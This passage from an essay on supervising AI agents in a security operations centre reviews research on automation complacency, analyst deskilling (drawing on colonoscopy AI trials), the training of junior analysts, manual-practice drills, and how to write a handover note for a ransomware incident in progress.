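*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes a later experiment with levels of automation between fully manual and fully automatic. While the automation worked, people performed best when it carried out the actions. After it failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. An analyst may be in the same position if she has watched an agent isolate hundreds of laptops but has never isolated one herself.

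Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, say a supervisor has to follow both the state of the system and the state of the automation. Their example is an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they intended an angle of 3.3 degrees. An analyst could make a similar mistake if she believed the agent was still isolating machines when its hourly cap had already suspended it.

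Good results can hide a team's poor awareness. In the emergency-response simulation of *Who/What is My Teammate* (2021), all-AI teams scored highest. People in mixed teams rated their team's shared understanding 58% lower than people in all-human teams did.

### People and automated defenders on a simulated network

Cleotilde Gonzalez's group at Carnegie Mellon University has studied how people defend simulated networks, alone and with software. Prebot, Du and Gonzalez (2023), in *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games*, had people watch incoming alerts and then analyse, clean or restore machines. Some faced a fast attacker that headed straight for its target, and others faced a slow one that wandered through the network. The fast attacker was harder to stop at first, but people learned to anticipate it and act first. This is an argument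 for drills, because analysts in a real centre face few such attackers and can't replay an attack for practice.

DDMLab's annual review (2025) lists an experiment in which Du and colleagues paired each person with one of three software teammates, which acted from memories of earlier episodes, by fixed rules, or at random. Teams with the memory-based software did best. The memory-based and rule-based teammates both saved people effort, but Du and colleagues warn that they might also encourage over-reliance. These teammates were small models of human decision-making, far simpler than an agent that reads logs and writes reports.

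Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026), in *Bounded Reasoning*, had 80 online workers from the software industry and two automated defenders play the same game, but never as a team. In each of 40 rounds, the defender protected one of six nodes while an automated attacker chose one to attack, and the attack succeeded only if that node was unprotected. Half of the people also saw forecasts of where the attacker was likely to go. Those who saw the forecasts protected 85.9% of the data by value, compared with 85.3% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

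We can learn little from the score itself. If both sides chose at random, the attacker would hit any given node one time in six, and the defender would leave it open five times in six. The expected loss would be 5/36 of the data, so random play would protect 86.1%. In the last ten rounds, people scored slightly higher than the automated defenders. But those defenders started out choosing mostly at random and had only 40 rounds to learn, so the result is not evidence of how people would compare with a current agent.

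People's choices were more informative than their scores. After a failed defence, they protected the same node again 8% or 13% of the time, depending on the group, less often than the 17% expected by chance. After a success, they did so 27% or 36% of the time. The automated defenders showed no such pattern. An attacker who knew about people's habit could follow a successful attack by striking the node the defender had just protected. The people with forecasts also finished sooner, in 378 seconds on average against 460. The experiment can't show whether they judged more efficiently or simply followed the forecasts.

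The game leaves out most of what makes a takeover difficult. Players saw the attacker's move after every round, whereas analysts often never learn whether they were right. Players also didn't have to deal with colleagues, angry customers or ambiguous logs, or continue a defence that software had begun.

Exercises with real teams are more realistic but give weaker comparisons. In *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, Blakely, Billings and colleagues gave a prototype defence agent to three of six teams, chosen at random, at a 2022 exercise. They judged its value by the teams' own reports and by how long systems, including a simulated power grid, stayed up. With so few teams, the trial could detect only a very large effect. Even if all three teams with the agent had beaten all three without it, chance alone would produce that result one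 time in 20.

Security competitions are larger, but participants solve puzzles rather than defend a network under attack. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 participants in a live event and found that teams handed more and more of the work to the AI as the event went on. The SOC manager who told Thurner and colleagues that reviews gradually disappear described the same drift.

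### Whether skills fade

Nobody appears to have compared how well security analysts investigate unaided before and after months of working with an agent. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel.

A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues caused the alarm. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, they compared examinations done without AI in the three months before four centres introduced it with those in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The margin of error for this fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

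A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
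|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI was statistically significant. Their apparent gain afterwards disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for differences between the doctors. The three who had found growths least often at the start did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may have been temporary, because Budzyń's team measured their unaided work while they were still using AI on other patients.

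That is plausible, but the Norwegian trial can't confirm it, since the doctors did no unaided examinations during the AI period. The two studies also conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the Norwegian margin of error for experienced doctors allows a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues cite Okumura and colleagues, who found that unaided detection did not decline over three years, although doctors may improve in that time anyway.

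The Polish arrangement is closer to a security centre's problem. An analyst who uses an agent every day has to take over on the day it fails, without weeks of manual work to recover her skills. She might also lose more skill than the doctors did, because they still carried out every examination themselves, while an agent may take over the whole investigation. However, spotting a growth on video is a different skill from reasoning about logs, and nobody knows whether the two fade at the same rate.

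*Toss If Perishable* (Hahn, Cherry and colleagues, 2026) draws on talks with a commercial SOC to divide analysts' skills into perishable and lasting ones. Perishable skills, such as knowing the features of a particular search tool, fade when an analyst stops using them. Lasting skills include knowing how to approach an incident, which data to ask for and how to connect the evidence. The distinction is useful for planning what analysts should practise, but it rests on practitioners' impressions, and reasoning skills could fade too if an agent does the reasoning.

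*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the decline of a skill that someone stopped using because AI took over the task. It is easier to detect than other harms to learning, because earlier assessments show what the person could do. A centre therefore has to test its analysts before it introduces the agent. If the illustrative centre's twelve analysts each judged 20 old alerts unaided, averaging 83% correct, and judged another 20 unaided six months later, a fall in accuracy of less than about seven percentage points could be due to chance. Half the team should take the second set first, so that a harder set isn't mistaken for a loss of skill.

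### Where senior analysts come from

A junior analyst who starts after the agent is deployed has no earlier score against which to measure a decline. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that if AI does all the ticket triage, log analysis and basic scanning, the industry's future experts will lose the work they need to train on. The senior analysts who supervise agents today learned by doing that work, and Bainbridge made the same observation about plant operators in 1983. The paper argues that this loss will happen but does not measure it. Confirming it would take years, and by then the missing senior analysts would be hard to replace.

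The usual reply is that agents can train juniors too, and the example of the illustrative centre gives this some support. Without the tool, an analyst who picks alerts at random sees about 80 real attacks in a working year of 220 days. The tool closes most of the harmless alerts, so with it she sees about 350. She gets far more practice with attacks but far less with harmless activity, which she also has to learn to recognise. She benefits only if she investigates the alerts instead of approving the agent's verdicts.

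People can perform better with a tool without learning from it. In the Norwegian trial, the inexperienced doctors clearly improved while the AI was on but showed no lasting gain. However, a smaller retrospective study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later work. The study covered only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

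The evidence from security is about what teams achieve while using AI, and even that is disputed. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others overall but only 1.69 times among the top 5%, which suggests weaker teams gained most. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) concludes nearly the opposite from the same event. Neither account shows how well beginners could work without AI afterwards.

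How juniors are introduced to the agent probably matters. In *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave people an unfamiliar logistics task and an AI partner. People who received early guidance on using the AI worked with it more robustly than those who learned at their own pace. A centre could guide its juniors by hiding the agent's report until they have written their own, then showing them both lists of searches side by side. A senior analyst should go through the disagreements with them, since the agent may be wrong.

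Hahn and colleagues tested another way to teach investigation, with 25 students in five sessions. The researchers attacked a network of 15 virtual machines and reduced the resulting logs to short, readable tables. The students received a ticket, a network diagram and a list of who could access what. To get more data, they had to ask a researcher and explain why they wanted it. At the end, they wrote a report. In the first scenario, they could find the intrusion by noticing that someone had opened files that the access list did not allow that person to open.

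The students enjoyed the sessions and thought them useful for their careers. The study didn't compare these students with others trained differently or follow them into a job. Asking for reasons is still worth copying, because the answers show a trainer how the junior is thinking, which a correct verdict on a ticket does not. An agent could take the researcher's role and let a junior work through last month's incidents this way.

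### Practice without the tool

A centre can keep some alerts for analysts to work by hand. Suppose each of the twelve analysts investigates three of the 118 flagged alerts a day from the original logs, without the agent's report. If checking a report takes two minutes and investigating by hand takes ten, the 36 alerts will take an extra 4.8 hours a day in total. About six of them will be real. The 38 random audits of closed alerts already give analysts practice with harmless ones, if they do them blind. The centre should choose the hand-worked alerts at random too, because analysts who can choose will tend to keep the easy or interesting ones.

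Handling single alerts doesn't prepare analysts to lead the response to an attack that lasts all night, so it helps if they take turns leading. In a centre with twelve analysts and one serious attack a month, each would lead about one response a year. If the same two senior analysts always take charge, nobody who has led a response is available when both are on holiday. Junior analysts can lead with a senior beside them, though this slows the response a little. Analysts should also take turns isolating machines, extending locks and restoring connections by hand.

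Drills let analysts practise for events that rarely happen. *Self-Regulation and Cognitive Agility in Cyber Operations* describes a 2017 military exercise with an attacking team, mentors and a control group. The control group sent participants scripted events by email, news article and web page. A security centre can run a smaller version in which the shift leader sends the events.

In one drill, the analysts should work without the agent. In two hours, about 167 alerts arrive at the illustrative centre and the three people on duty can examine 36, so the drill tests whether they choose the right ones. The centre can run it on a copy of the queue, with a few planted attacks, while the agent and other colleagues watch the real queue. If the team opens alerts in order of arrival, it will reach about one planted attack in five. A team that practises ranking alerts by type and by the value of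 the machine ought to do better, and the centre can use the drill to measure the improvement.

Another drill should interrupt an attack halfway through, when the agent has already acted and the analyst has only its handover note.

### A handover note for an attack in progress

Suppose that Weber's account really was stolen. The agent has locked it and isolated the laptop, but files begin to encrypt on other machines. At 02:58 the agent isolates its fifth laptop within the hour, reaches its cap and pages an analyst. She might receive this:

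> Ransomware contained. The agent isolated five infected laptops and locked the compromised account. No evidence of spread to the payment server.

Every sentence has some basis in the logs, but after reading them together she would go back to her other alerts. A usable note states the next decision first. As in the earlier explanation, the phrases in brackets stand for links.

| Part | Note at 03:02 |
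|---|---|
| Decide now | Laptop LT-217 raised an encryption alert at 03:01 and is still connected. The agent can't isolate it until you lift the cap. |
| Deadline | Weber's account unlocks at 03:33 unless you extend the lock. |
| What has happened | A login to Weber's account from 203.0.113.7 at 02:14, 6 GB sent out at 02:31, and encryption on four other laptops from 02:43 (records). Suspected but not confirmed: the intruder reached them from Weber's laptop. |
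| What the agent has done | Locked Weber's account at 02:33. Isolated Weber's laptop at 02:36 and the other four by 02:58 (list, with commands to reconnect). |
| Ruled out | A planned software installation: the IT department's change records, checked at 02:49, list none. Logins to the payment server from the five isolated laptops between 02:00 and 02:55 (search). |
| Not checked | The payment server after 02:55, and any login to it from LT-217. Whether the intruder has a second account. |
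| Still running | A search of all laptops for the encrypting program, due at 03:10. Triage continues. Containment has stopped, and no commands are waiting. |
| People | Weber did not answer the phone at 02:50. Nobody has called the payment server's owner. |

An agent that has crashed can't write a handover note, so ordinary software should update the note's list of actions, deadlines and running searches from the action log throughout the case. The language model can add the suspected course of the attack, marked as a suspicion. If a colleague hands the case over in person, the analyst taking it should first say in her own words what is happening and what she'll do next. This makes her work through the information, and her colleague can correct a misunderstanding before it does any harm.

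To test the note, the centre can replay the case for analysts who haven't seen it. The shift leader adds a login from LT-217 to the payment server at 02:57, two minutes after the agent's search ended and from a machine the search didn't cover. Five minutes into the drill, the leader blanks the screens and asks the analysts which machines are still connected, what will happen at 03:33, and what the agent has and hasn't established about the payment server. The drill continues until after 03:33.

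| What analysts do in the drill | Likely fault in the note |
|---|---|
| Leave LT-217 connected while they read | The urgent decision isn't at the top |
| Let Weber's account unlock | The deadline is missing or buried |
| Treat the payment server as safe | The note omits which machines and times the search covered |
| Check the change records again | The result has no time or link, so they don't trust it |

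If only one analyst lets the account unlock, that analyst may need more practice, but if most do, the centre should rewrite the note. To compare two versions, it can give each to six of its twelve analysts. If all six with the new version extend the lock and only two with the old one do, chance would produce a gap that large in the new version's favour about 3% of the time. Detecting a smaller difference would take more drills, each with a different attack, because analysts who have played this one already know about 03:33.
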